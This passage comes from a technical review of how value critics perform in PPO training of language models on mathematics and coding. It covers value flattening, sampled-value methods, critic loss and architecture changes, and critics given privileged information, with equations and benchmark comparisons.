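A critic would help the policy gradient most by telling good next steps from bad ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest reference value. The critic's accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from random guessing for most of training and improved only slightly. The nine-continuation averages were far more accurate.

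Yet the same critics had an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9 against reference values, which Kazemnejad and colleagues took as a sign of a well-trained critic. The two results are compatible because values vary both between prompts, some of which are easier than others, and within a response, as the chance of success rises and falls.

Suppose half the prompts have a value of 0.75 and half have 0.25. During a response, the value is 0.125 above the prompt's value half of the time and 0.125 below it the other half. The variance between prompts is 0.25² = 0.0625, and the variance within responses is 0.125² = 0.0156, for a total of 0.0781. A critic that recognises the prompt's difficulty and then never changes its prediction has an explained variance of

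1 − 0.0156/0.0781 = 0.8

This critic predicts the same value for all five next steps, so using it to pick the best one is no better than chance. Small random fluctuations in its output would barely change the explained variance, but they would determine how the steps are ranked.

Practitioners normally monitor explained variance against observed rewards, which makes the problem even harder to see. In this example the rewards have a variance of 0.25. The flat critic explains 0.0625/0.25 = 25% of it and a perfect critic explains 0.0781/0.25 = 31%, so learning everything possible about individual steps would raise explained variance by only six percentage points.

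A flat critic provides roughly the same information as a group baseline, since both estimate the value of the prompt. It can therefore make training much more stable even though its estimates don't distinguish between individual steps.

### Missed changes within a response

Li and colleagues compared predictions with sampled values throughout responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and took 64 responses from a fixed set of prompts. At every 5% of a response's length, they sampled 128 continuations and added more, up to 256, until the 95% confidence interval was no wider than ±0.04.

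The sampled values often jumped between neighbouring positions, but the changes in the critic's predictions clustered near zero whatever the size of the sampled change, and some went in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues call this *value flattening*. They chose the individual responses they plot for their large jumps, so these plots illustrate the failure but don't show how common it is. The comparison of neighbouring positions is better evidence of a general pattern.

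They also divided the critic's squared error into the error in its average prediction for a response and the error in how its predictions vary around that average. As training went on, the PPO critic's average prediction became better at separating correct responses from wrong ones, while a shrinking share of the variation in its predictions lay within responses. Part of the improvement in separating responses may again come from recognising easy prompts, because the test pooled responses to different prompts.

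Wang and colleagues measured the direction of change on a larger sample. At five stages in the training of Qwen3-8B-Base, they took 64 training prompts, sampled eight responses to each, and estimated the value at nine positions per response by sampling 128 continuations from each position. This gave 4,096 intervals between neighbouring positions at each stage. Among intervals where the sampled value changed, *sign accuracy* is the share in which the critic's prediction moved in the same direction.

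The PPO critic's sign accuracy was 50.34% at the first stage and 45.91% at the last. In one response, the model correctly derived sin² x = 0 and then claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The sampled value fell by 0.992 over this claim, and the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

A critic can score below 50% without having learned the reverse of the truth. Value changes average to zero over the policy's own responses, but rises and falls need not be equally common, since the value might rise a little at most steps and fall a lot at a few. A critic whose predictions drift downwards in every response, regardless of the true values, would then score below 50%.

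### Why the predictions come out flat

With λ = 1, every prefix of a response has the same training target, the final reward R. Li and colleagues argue that this pushes the critic towards flat predictions. Write v_t for the prediction at position t, and v̄ for the average prediction over a response of T tokens. Then the critic's loss on that response is

(1/T) Σ_t (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ_t (v_t − v̄)²

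The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalizes any differences among them.

The equation is exact for each response, but it does not follow that the best critic is flat. The expected squared error at each prefix is still smallest at the true value. A critic that follows the true values pays the penalty, but its average prediction also gets closer to the reward. In the three-token example, the expected loss divides as follows:

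| Critic | Error of the average prediction | Variance within the response | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 0.352 | 0.228 | 0 | 0.228 |
| Predicts the exact values | 0.147 | 0.025 | 0.172 |

When the critic's predictions follow the true values, the penalty rises by 0.025 but the rest of the loss falls by 0.081. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the penalty would therefore not flatten the predictions at all. The flattening must come from limited data, the way the network learns, or both.

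Limited data can have this effect because nearly every prefix in a long response occurs only once. Suppose two responses to a prompt share no text after the prompt, and one is right and the other wrong. A critic that predicts 1 throughout the first response and 0 throughout the second has no error after the prompt, and its predictions are flat within each response. The critic can learn which step made the first response succeed only by comparing many responses with similar steps and different outcomes.

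The network's updates add to the problem. If h_t is the hidden state at position t, the gradient for the final layer's weights from that position is 2(v_t − R)h_t. If all the predictions for a wrong answer are above zero, the update from every position lowers the prediction there. Neighbouring prefixes share almost all their text, so their hidden states are similar, and an update for one also changes the predictions for the others. Li and colleagues found that gradients from different positions stayed closely aligned throughout training, though less so for positions farther apart.

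They also tested critics in FrozenLake, a standard environment where an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. A grid has few enough states to compare the critic's predictions with the true values. With the training settings fixed, predictions were smoother and less accurate on larger grids. This shows that flattening is not unique to text. It also fits the explanation that flattening comes from limited data, because the same amount of training has to cover more states.

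The changing policy is another possible cause, since it changes the values the critic is learning. Wang and colleagues tested this indirectly by training critics on Qwen3-8B-Base with the policy fixed. A standard critic still failed, with a sign accuracy of only 50.51% (95% confidence interval 49.15% to 51.79%), though a changing policy may make the critic even less accurate during training.

### Training on sampled values

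Since VinePPO changes only the value estimates, comparing it with PPO shows how much the critic's errors reduce PPO's performance. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models on MATH and on GSM8K, an easier set of grade-school problems. Every method used 64 responses per question in total. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Method | RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH |
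|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.3 | 15.5 | 69.6 | 32.8 |
| RLOO | 44.5 | 17.3 | 75.3 | 36.8 |
| GRPO | 44.6 | 17.8 | 74.8 | 36.4 |
| PPO | 50.1 | 18.1 | 78.9 | 42.8 |
| VinePPO | 53.4 | 23.0 | 80.1 | 46.0 |

VinePPO scored highest in all four cases, beating PPO by 1.2 to 4.9 percentage points. The gap was larger on the harder dataset for both models. PPO also beat both group methods in all four cases, despite its inaccurate critic. This seems to conflict with the idea that such a critic is no better than a group baseline. Either the critic's predictions contained some useful information about individual steps, or other differences between the algorithms helped PPO.

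Accuracy also rose with the number of continuations sampled per step, K. For RhoMath, it was 19.9% on MATH with K = 1, 21.2% with K = 3 and 23.0% with K = 9. On GSM8K it was 50.1%, 51.9% and 53.4%. Even one continuation per step did at least as well as the critic, which reached 18.1% on MATH and 50.1% on GSM8K. With K = 1, each value estimate is either 0 or 1, so the advantages are extremely noisy, but they are correct on average at each step.

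Sampling lengthened each training step from 80 to 380 seconds for the smaller model, RhoMath, and from 312 to 583 seconds for the larger one, DeepSeekMath. But VinePPO needed fewer steps, and on MATH it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with RhoMath and two thirds of the time with DeepSeekMath. It also saved the memory a critic would use, which Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate at 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model and the data its optimiser stores.

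These time savings depend on solutions being short. Sampling nine continuations from each step of a ten-step solution adds about as many tokens as 45 full responses. For a 100-step solution, it adds about as many as 450 full responses, and each of those responses is also longer.

The critic had particular trouble with more varied text. Kazemnejad and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, from 0.6 to 0.8 and 1.0 during the first third of training. VinePPO learned faster at the higher temperatures, but PPO did not benefit from them, and its training diverged at 1.0.

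### Training the critic at fewer positions

Li and colleagues tried to reduce flattening without extra sampling. Their method, SP³O, applies the critic's loss only at the points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, plus a fourth point at 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value for every prefix, and the policy update is the same as in PPO.

The new critic followed the sampled values more closely than the PPO critic did. With each response's average subtracted, its squared error was 36% lower at 30% of the way through the response, 11% lower at 60% and 21% lower at 90%. The critic was trained at these same positions, so the improvement could be smaller elsewhere. The hidden states within a response also became more varied.

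Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.6% with PPO. The best results came with three to eight positions, and the advantage mostly disappeared with 16 or 64. Li and colleagues note that the results varied considerably between runs.

Their explanation is that fewer positions weaken the variance penalty and avoid redundant updates, but one of their own comparisons casts doubt on this. With three positions chosen at random, the score was 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. If the positions are drawn anew for each response, the loss at three random positions equals, in expectation, the average loss over the whole response, so on average it favours flat predictions just as strongly. Random positions do include far fewer neighbouring tokens. Three random positions are all at least 5% of the response apart (200 tokens in a response of 4,000) 73% of the time.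 Avoiding redundant updates should therefore have raised the score at least a little, but it didn't.

The choice of positions seems to matter more than their number. Fixed positions at 20%, 50% and 80% gave a score of 44.7%, close to the main result. Leaving out the extra position near the end of long responses lowered the score to 44.1% and raised the rate of repetitive text from 1.1% to 18.3%. It remains unclear why three fixed positions work so much better than three random ones.

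### Building the value from changes in log-odds

Wang and colleagues changed what the critic's network outputs, so that it predicts changes in value directly. Their design starts from Bayes' rule. When the policy adds the token y to the prefix s, the chances of success and failure become

V(sy) = V(s) P(y|s, success) / π(y|s)

1 − V(sy) = (1 − V(s)) P(y|s, failure) / π(y|s)

Here P(y|s, success) is the probability of y among the continuations that end in success. Dividing the first equation by the second removes π(y|s) and gives the *odds* of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

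V(sy)/(1 − V(sy)) = V(s)/(1 − V(s)) × P(y|s, success)/P(y|s, failure)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each token adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. The amount is positive if the token is more common in successful continuations than in failed ones.

In the three-token example, 72.7% of successful responses start with *b*, compared with 22.2% of failed ones, a ratio of 3.27. The odds of success at the start are 0.352/0.648 = 0.543. Multiplying them by 3.27 gives odds of 1.78, which correspond to 0.64, the correct value after *b*.

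In TPPO, the critic outputs one number at each position, and the logistic function converts the running total of these numbers into a prediction v_t between 0 and 1. The loss is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the critic gave to the actual outcome R. The true value minimises this loss on average. Training doesn't require labels for the individual outputs. Each output affects the prediction at its own position and all later ones, so the gradient of the loss with respect to that output is the sum of the errors v_t − R from that position onwards, divided by the length of the response.

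A critic with this design can still make flat predictions by outputting zero at every position after the first. It can produce any sequence of predictions strictly between 0 and 1, as can a standard critic that uses the logistic function. If the running total helps, it does so by making changes in the prediction easier to learn.

The outputs that Wang and colleagues report also suggest that the critic starts with no estimate of how hard the problem is. At the first position, the outputs had a mean of −0.027 and a standard deviation of 0.005, which corresponds to a prediction of about 0.49 for practically every prompt. Using a separate output layer for the first position let the outputs vary more, but training became less stable.

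With the policy fixed, TPPO reached a sign accuracy of 52.71%, compared with 50.70% for a standard critic trained on the same cross-entropy loss. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Counting only changes larger than one standard error, the accuracies were 53.94% and 51.14%. When the policy was also training, TPPO led the PPO critic by 6.8 points at the last stage, mostly because the PPO critic had fallen below 50% while TPPO was at about 52.7%.

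Wang and colleagues report a much larger gain in how often the advantages had the right sign, 15 to 20 points over the last four stages. This is weak evidence of better credit assignment. At λ = 1 the advantage estimate is R − v(s_t). TPPO's predictions are always between 0 and 1, so its advantages are positive for every correct response and negative for every wrong one, whatever the critic has learned. The reference advantage has the same sign unless all 128 continuations received the same reward as the response, in which case it is zero and counts as a mismatch.

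TPPO's score on this test therefore depends only on how often its policy's continuations all agree with the response's outcome. PPO's policy produced such unanimous results more often as training continued, which also left more intervals with no change in the sampled value. The difference between the two methods in the share of intervals with a change closely matches the reported gain:

| Training step | Intervals with a change, PPO | Intervals with a change, TPPO | Difference | Reported gain in advantage signs |
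|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.5% | 69.4% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 58.7% | 72.5% | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| 300 | 53.4% | 68.2% | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 400 | 47.5% | 67.3% | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 48.6% | 67.6% | 19.0 | 19.4 |

### Benchmark gains and their baselines

Both changes to the critic clearly improved the policy. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, and the set of benchmarks is nearly the same for the two methods.

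| Starting model | Change to the critic | PPO | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Loss at three or four positions (SP³O) | 37.6 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Loss at three or four positions (SP³O) | 48.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Running total of log-odds (TPPO) | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Running total of log-odds (TPPO) | 37.5 | 45.9 |

The two groups' PPO scores for the 8-billion-parameter model differ by 11 points, more than either method gained. TPPO's 45.9% is below the 48.5% that Li and colleagues got from ordinary PPO. The groups trained on different problems and evaluated slightly differently, so the scores are not directly comparable, but part of TPPO's gain may come from a weak baseline.

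Wang and colleagues also found gains on other tasks. With Qwen3-4B and one response per prompt, the mathematics average rose from 54.0% to 64.1%. On five coding benchmarks with Qwen3.5-9B, TPPO beat PPO by 7.0 points on average. The largest difference was on LiveCodeBench, where PPO lowered the model's score from 61.9% to 57.6% and TPPO raised it to 73.1%.

Such gains are hard to attribute to a two-point improvement in sign accuracy. Both groups used λ = 1 in their main experiments, so the critic served only as a baseline, and better predictions could help only by making the updates less noisy. Li and colleagues point out that because a batch is finite, the critic's errors within a response can still distort an individual update, and PPO's clipping can make the effect last over several updates. The loss function also matters. A standard critic did better with cross-entropy than with squared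 error, though not as well as TPPO, while TPPO with squared error deteriorated early in training.

### How much the references can resolve

The sampled references are also noisy. When the true value is 0.5, a reference estimated from 256 continuations has a standard deviation of 0.03, so even a perfect critic would fall outside the 0.05 tolerance about 11% of the time.

Changes in value are harder to measure than values themselves. With 128 continuations at each end of an interval and values near 0.5, the measured change has a standard deviation of 0.06. If the true change is 0.03, even a perfect critic would match the sign of the measured change only about 68% of the time. When most changes are small, scores near 50% are therefore weaker evidence against a critic than they seem. But noise can't fully explain the low scores, because the PPO critic also missed some very large jumps, and the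 standard critics stayed at about 51% when Wang and colleagues excluded changes below one standard error.

Many intervals also contain no detectable change in value. By the last stage of PPO training, the sampled value was identical at both ends of 51% of the intervals, and it changed by more than one standard error in only 33%. A flat prediction is correct where the value is constant, so the critic fails on a minority of intervals, but those are the ones where accurate credit would make a difference.

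The positions were also far apart. In an 8,000-token response, each interval used by Wang and colleagues covers 800 tokens, so a rise and a fall in expected value within one interval can cancel out. A critic might estimate the net change over an interval accurately and still be wrong about most of its tokens, or miss the net change while being right about most of them.

All the direct measurements come from mathematics problems and critics for models with at most 8 billion parameters. The only results for the 9-billion-parameter coding model are benchmark scores. The critics also made each prediction in one pass, unlike the critics that Shan and colleagues let reason in text first. Larger critics may well distinguish steps better, but these experiments did not test any.

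## Experiments that change the critic's design or inputs

The critics may have predicted poorly because they were too small, or because a single pass allows too little computation. Shan and colleagues tested both explanations in April 2026 with critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They expected size alone to help little because, in theory, a transformer can do only limited computation in one pass.

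### What one pass can compute

A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel. A longer input increases the work in each layer but not the number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that such a pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, assuming that the precision of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, where a gate may check whether enough of its inputs are on.

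The class P contains every yes-or-no problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including problems where each step seems to depend on the result of the previous one. The *P-complete* problems are the hardest in P, and if any of them were in TC⁰, all of P would be. Most complexity theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller than P. If so, no fixed-depth pass can solve a P-complete problem for inputs of every size.

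Shan and colleagues cite a construction by Feng and Zhong in which computing the optimal value, the expected reward under the best possible choices, is P-complete. A critic in PPO instead predicts the value under the current policy, but a simple example extends the argument to this case. Suppose each prompt describes a logic circuit and its inputs, the policy always answers "true", and the reward is 1 if the circuit's output is true and 0 otherwise. The value of the prompt is then the circuit's output, and evaluating a circuit is a standard P-complete problem.

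Predicting the value approximately is just as hard here as predicting it exactly, because any estimate within 0.4 of the value reveals the circuit's output. Yet a single sampled continuation gives the exact value, since the policy is deterministic and the scoring program evaluates the circuit. For the earlier coin-flipping prompts, the exact values are #P-hard to compute, but sampling approximates them well.

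A critic that writes out its reasoning runs another forward pass for every token. With polynomially many tokens, a transformer can solve every problem in P, so it can evaluate the circuit. It still can't compute the exact values of the coin-flipping prompts unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

Like the #P-hardness proofs, these theorems concern only the worst case. They don't establish whether a typical mathematics prompt contains a long chain of dependent steps, or whether a critic has to follow such a chain to make a decent estimate. A partial solution also leaves the critic less to compute. If the policy has already written down the output of every gate, a single pass can check all the gates in parallel. The hard cases are therefore the prompt and the early prefixes, where the policy has yet to write most of its reasoning.

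### Larger critics and critics that reason

Shan and colleagues froze the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics to predict its values, so that they could study the critic separately from the rest of training. They tested these critics on 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems, using 16 continuations from each prefix as the reference. They tuned the training settings for each critic size and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

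The standard critics had nearly the same error at every size, and their results varied sharply between seeds. Shan and colleagues interpret this as support for a limit on what one pass can express. The variation between seeds suggests a different problem, because all critics of one size can represent the same functions. If some runs end with a much larger error than others, they missed a solution that the network could represent. Noisy targets could also have limited every size equally, since each training response supplied only one reward.

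Their alternative, GenAC, uses a critic that keeps the language model's normal output layer. It writes a short assessment of the partial solution and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the software divides by 10. The critic's prompt states the size of the policy and a running average of its recent rewards. Training first has the critic imitate assessments written by GPT-5 and then applies reinforcement learning, with a reward of

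1 − (R − v)²

where R is the response's reward and v is the critic's prediction. Like a squared-error loss, this reward favours the score closest to the true value.

This critic had a lower error than the standard one at every model size. Its error also fell steadily as the model grew and varied much less between seeds. The table gives the mean squared error of several text critics, with and without the information about the policy.

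| Critic | With information about the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without training | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, without training | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitating GPT-5 | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same critic after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

GPT-5 is far better at mathematics than the policy, but it predicted the policy's success poorly. The value of a partial solution depends on both whether it is correct and how often the policy would finish it correctly. A critic learns that frequency mainly by training on the policy's results. After this training, removing the description of the policy raised the critic's error only slightly.

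In a separate comparison on the same kind of problem, the standard critic had an error of 0.067 and the text critic 0.053. Noise in the 16-continuation references accounts for up to 0.016 of each figure, so the relative difference in true error is somewhat larger than it looks. The gap was wider on problems unlike the text critic's training data. On AIME 2024, for example, the standard critic's error was 0.052 and the text critic's was 0.025.

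The text critic was also better at choosing the best next segment. Given eight candidates, it picked the one with the highest sampled value 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the standard critic and 12.5% expected from random guessing.

The effect on the policy was small. After 200 training steps, a single run of GenAC averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks. Three runs of PPO with a pretrained standard critic averaged 50.9%, and the best reached 51.2%. Three runs of GRPO averaged 50.0%. Most of GenAC's improvement came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two small sets of competition problems.

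GenAC also needs more computation because its critic writes about 300 tokens for every segment of about 120 tokens that the policy writes. Shan and colleagues estimate that a training step takes about 2.1 times as much computation as in PPO and 3.8 times as much as in GRPO. They compared the methods after equal numbers of steps, so the result doesn't show that GenAC would do better with equal computation. Using fewer segments or shorter assessments would reduce the computation needed.

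### Predicting a distribution over rewards

*Start Classifying*, from August 2026, changes the critic's loss and final layer but keeps the single pass. The critic outputs a probability for each of 101 equal intervals, or *bins*, between −0.1 and 1.1, instead of one number. Its prediction is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. The policy update uses only this average, so the rest of PPO stays the same.

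The training target is a narrow bell curve around the observed reward, spread over a few neighbouring bins. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the critic's output. For a prefix with value V, the best output puts probability V near a reward of 1 and the rest near 0, so its average is V. Minimizing squared error also gives V as the ideal prediction, as *Start Classifying* acknowledges, so any benefit must come from how the network learns.

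The experiments compared several targets on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The middle column shows average accuracy over 256 attempts per problem on five competition benchmarks, and the last column shows the share of problems solved at least once in those attempts.

| Critic's training target | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One number, squared error | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| Two classes, success and failure | 15.5% | 45.7% |
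| 101 bins, all probability in the nearest bin | 14.9% | 43.6% |
| 101 bins, probability split between the two nearest bins | 17.6% | 45.0% |
| 101 bins, narrow bell curve | 18.7% | 48.1% |

*Start Classifying* attributes the improvement to the smoothed target, not to classification or a larger output layer. But with λ = 1 and rewards of 0 or 1, the targets put almost all their probability on a few bins near 0 and a few near 1. Splitting a target between the two nearest bins moves only about 8% of its probability out of the nearest one, if the bins are the same in both versions, so it is hard to see why this would raise accuracy by 2.7 points. Differences between training runs may account for part of the gain, and the comparison gives only one score per target.

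Better evidence comes from other settings, where the method raised the average by 1.9 points on Qwen3-4B-Base, 1.7 on mathematics with a code interpreter and 2.2 on questions that require web search. Venkatraman and colleagues also saw a small benefit from a two-class loss in early tests, in line with Wang and colleagues' results for cross-entropy.

The predictions also improved, though they remained inaccurate. On AIME 2024 prefixes with 256 continuations each, the calibration error fell from about 0.26 to 0.21. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates among prefixes with similar predictions.

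*Start Classifying* also emphasises that the new critic produced more balanced advantages. With squared error, the average advantage on AIME 2024 was +0.23 for correct responses and −0.60 for wrong ones. With the new loss it was +0.46 and −0.47. But balance is not in itself a sign of accuracy. An exact critic's advantages average to zero over all responses, so if a share p of them succeeds,

(average size of negative advantages) / (average size of positive advantages) = p / (1 − p)

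This ratio is 1 only at a success rate of 50%. If a policy succeeds a quarter of the time, an exact critic would give each failure a third of the weight of each success.

### Pairs of small critics

If limited data causes much of a critic's error, averaging several critics should help. Suppose two critics have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of c. The error of their average then has a variance of

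σ²(1 + c)/2

Averaging two critics' predictions halves the error variance if their errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it if the errors are identical. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found that two critics copied from the same pretrained model and trained on the same responses made nearly identical predictions, so averaging them barely helped.

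AsyPPO divides the responses to each prompt between two critics, so both critics train on every prompt but neither trains on the other's responses. The paper's abstract instead describes the split as "disjoint prompt shards". With this split, the critics' predictions differed more and the policy improved more than with the simple pair.

The critics could be much smaller than the policy. Training a 14-billion-parameter policy failed with one 1.7-billion-parameter critic but succeeded with two. Adding more critics helped little. Using the two small critics instead of a full-size one reduced peak memory by about 20%.

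AsyPPO beat PPO by more than 6 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and by about 3 on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. In these runs, AsyPPO also left the 20% of tokens where the critics agree most out of the policy update, and the 20% where they disagree most out of the bonus for varied output. In one test with heavy reuse of data, the first change alone added about 6 points. Dropping tokens from the policy update also changes the expected gradient, which a baseline never does. The overall improvement is therefore weak evidence of how much more accurate the averaged predictions were.

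Liu and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter policy became steadily more accurate on MATH-500 as they increased each critic from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with Shan and colleagues' finding that critic error stayed flat as critics grew. The two experiments differ in many ways, including that Liu and colleagues measured the policy's accuracy, while Shan and colleagues measured the critic's error on a frozen policy. Still, the accuracy gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that a single-pass critic doesn't benefit from being larger.

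### A critic trained in advance and frozen

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DVPO, which trains the critic once on a fixed set of scored responses and freezes it before reinforcement learning begins. The critic's input includes sample questions and answers from the policy, so its predictions can depend on which policy is generating the response.

They argue that RLHF first trains a reward model on human preferences and then trains a critic on that model's scores, so the critic learns nothing about human preferences that wasn't already in the data. This is true, but a critic also has to learn how the current policy tends to continue a response, and the preference data doesn't contain that. Their proof that the two approaches are equivalent assumes that the frozen model's predictions are close to the true values of the policy being trained, which may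 not hold once the policy has changed.

DVPO also differs from PPO with λ = 1 in that it uses the frozen model's prediction for each token as the advantage, with no observed reward in the update. Errors in the model can therefore bias the gradient, and later rewards do not correct them.

On chat tasks, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, DVPO scored 39.2 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 36.3 for PPO. It also reduced memory use by 30–40% and training time by 30–45%. On held-out responses from the preference dataset, the frozen model was 68.1% accurate and PPO's critic 60.6%. That test favors the frozen model, which trained on the same kind of data, while PPO's critic trained to predict scores for its own policy's responses. Huang and colleagues note that a frozen critic may fail when conditions change a lot during training. They did not test long mathematical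 reasoning, which is a harder case than chat because a policy's accuracy may rise from 15% to 50%.

### When extra information leaves the gradient unbiased

A critic runs only during training, so its input can include things that the policy will never have, such as the correct answer. Let z be this *privileged* information and B(s, z) the critic's prediction. For a fixed prefix s, the baseline contributes the following to the expected gradient:

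Σ_z P(z|s) B(s, z) Σ_y P(y|s, z) ∇log π(y|s)

If z is independent of the next token given the prefix, P(y|s, z) = π(y|s). The inner sum is then zero, as for an ordinary baseline, so the extra information adds no bias, whatever the critic predicts.

The condition fails if z contains information about the token the policy is about to choose. Suppose the critic in the three-token example receives that token and predicts V(sy) exactly. The reward minus this prediction averages to zero after every token, so the expected gradient is 0 instead of 0.3456, and the policy learns nothing. Giving the critic the response's own reward has the same effect.

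Reference answers and other responses to the same prompt meet the condition, because nothing the policy writes next can change them. In a multi-turn task, error messages already in the prefix also meet it, but later ones do not, because they depend on what the policy writes next. As with an ordinary critic, the guarantee requires λ = 1.

One way privileged information can reduce the variance is by giving the critic a fact that can't be inferred from the prefix. Suppose a hidden coin flip decides whether a three-token response needs two *b*s or two *a*s to succeed. After *bb*, the critic's best prediction is 0.5 without the flip's result as an input, but with it the critic can predict the outcome exactly.

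The information may instead only make the prediction easier. The solution of a Sudoku follows from the puzzle, so giving it to the critic doesn't change the exact value of a partial response. If the policy is fixed, other responses to the same prompt don't change it either. The policy generates them independently, so once the prefix is known, they add no information about whether this response will succeed.

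Real critics, however, are far from exact and must follow a changing policy. Recent responses show how well the current policy handles the problem and which mistakes it makes. Venkatraman and colleagues acknowledge that extra context can help even if the critic could in principle infer it from the prefix.

### Critics with answers and other attempts

*LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman et al., August 2026) compared a critic given extra information with an ordinary critic and a group baseline, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three kinds of task. In Reasoning Gym, a collection of short puzzles, the extra information was the correct answer. In CodeIO, where the policy predicts a program's inputs or outputs, it was the other three responses in the group and their rewards. In Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn, it was the completed grid.

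The privileged critic led to the highest rewards in every setting, and its predictions explained more of the variation in rewards than the ordinary critic's. The benefit was largest in Sudoku, where the ordinary critic did worse than the group baseline. To judge whether a half-filled grid can still be completed, a critic without the solution has to solve much of the puzzle itself. In CodeIO, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group baseline and the privileged critic did better than both, even though its extra input came from responses the policy had generated anyway.

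The ordinary critic may have been weaker than necessary because both critics had only 20 updates before policy training began. Each experiment used two or three seeds. The runs with critics used two more eight-GPU machines than those with group baselines, so the comparison between the two critics is fairer than the comparison with group baselines.

These experiments used λ = 1. In another test on Reasoning Gym, lowering λ to 0.999888 for the policy's advantages clearly raised the rewards with both critics. At that value, the final reward of an 8,192-token response keeps about 40% of its weight at the first token. This adds some bias, but the reduction in noise seems to have outweighed it here.

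*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) gives the critic two other labelled responses to the same problem, one correct and one wrong. If the other responses are all correct or all wrong, the critic receives two of that kind, plus the correct answer if they are all wrong. Training already uses eight responses per prompt, so this requires no extra generation.

They also varied the critic's input to find out which part helped. The table gives average accuracy on five competition benchmarks.

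| Critic's input besides the prefix | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (PPO) | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| Correct final answer | 45.6% | 48.5% |
| Other responses without labels | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Labelled responses with the same outcome | 43.6% | 48.6% |
| One correct and one wrong response, labelled | 50.3% | 51.6% |

The correct answer alone gave only a small part of the benefit. A contrasting pair shows a solution that works and a mistake the policy tends to make, with each labelled. But two labelled responses with the same outcome helped surprisingly little, since many of those pairs would have contained full correct solutions. As in the loss experiments, each variant has only one score, so differences of one or two points are hard to interpret.

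The new critic's predictions were more accurate when measured against 256 continuations. At the last position tested, its mean squared error was about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the PPO critic. Given one successful and one unsuccessful response, it assigned the successful one a higher value about 94% of the time at that position, compared with about 78% for the PPO critic. The gap was largest near the end, where the new critic can compare the answer the policy is about to give with the one in the correct response.

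This makes it easier to judge a whole response than to find the step that decided it. In the most common types of step, the correlation between the critic's predicted changes in value from one step to the next and the sampled changes was about 0.2. This is better than PPO's correlation, which was close to zero, but the critic still missed most of the variation between steps.

The extra input also made up for the critic's size when the critic was much smaller. A privileged critic with 0.6 billion parameters explained 66% of the variation in rewards for the 4-billion-parameter policy, while PPO's critic, almost seven times as large, explained 45%. The policy trained with the small critic reached 47.8%, still 4.3 points above PPO.

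### Mixing the critic with a group baseline

Early in training the critic may be worse than the group average, and later it may be better. Venkatraman and colleagues' other method, TETHER, combines the two:

b = (1 − ρ) B + ρ v(s)

where B is the average reward of the other responses in the group and v(s) is the critic's prediction. The weight ρ starts at 0, which gives the group baseline, and ρ = 1 gives the critic's. After each batch, the algorithm finds the ρ that would have predicted the rewards best, and updates a running average. It applies the new weight only to the next batch, because a weight fitted to a batch's own rewards would make each baseline depend on the reward of the response it applies to.

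Minimising the expected squared difference between R and b gives

ρ = E[(R − B)(v − B)] / E[(v − B)²]

If the errors of B and v average to zero and are independent of each other, with variances σ_B² and σ_v², the best weight on the critic becomes σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_v²). For example, suppose a prefix in a group of four still has the prompt's value of 0.5. The average of the other three rewards then has a variance of σ_B² = 0.25/3 = 0.083. If σ_v² is 0.04, the best weight on the critic is 0.68, and the combined baseline's error has a variance of 0.027, lower than that of either baseline alone.

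TETHER outperformed the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, including formal proofs. It beat the group baseline on two of them, roughly matched it on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku. The weight on the critic ended up highest on Sudoku, although training with the critic alone had gone worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that the critic's poor initial predictions slow the policy's early learning, and that the policy never catches up even though the critic later becomes useful.

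A single weight also applies equally to every position in a response. How much the critic improves on the group average probably changes during a response, since a nearly complete Sudoku grid is easier to judge than an empty one. Venkatraman and colleagues propose separate weights for different positions but have not tested them.

### Computation, loss, data or information

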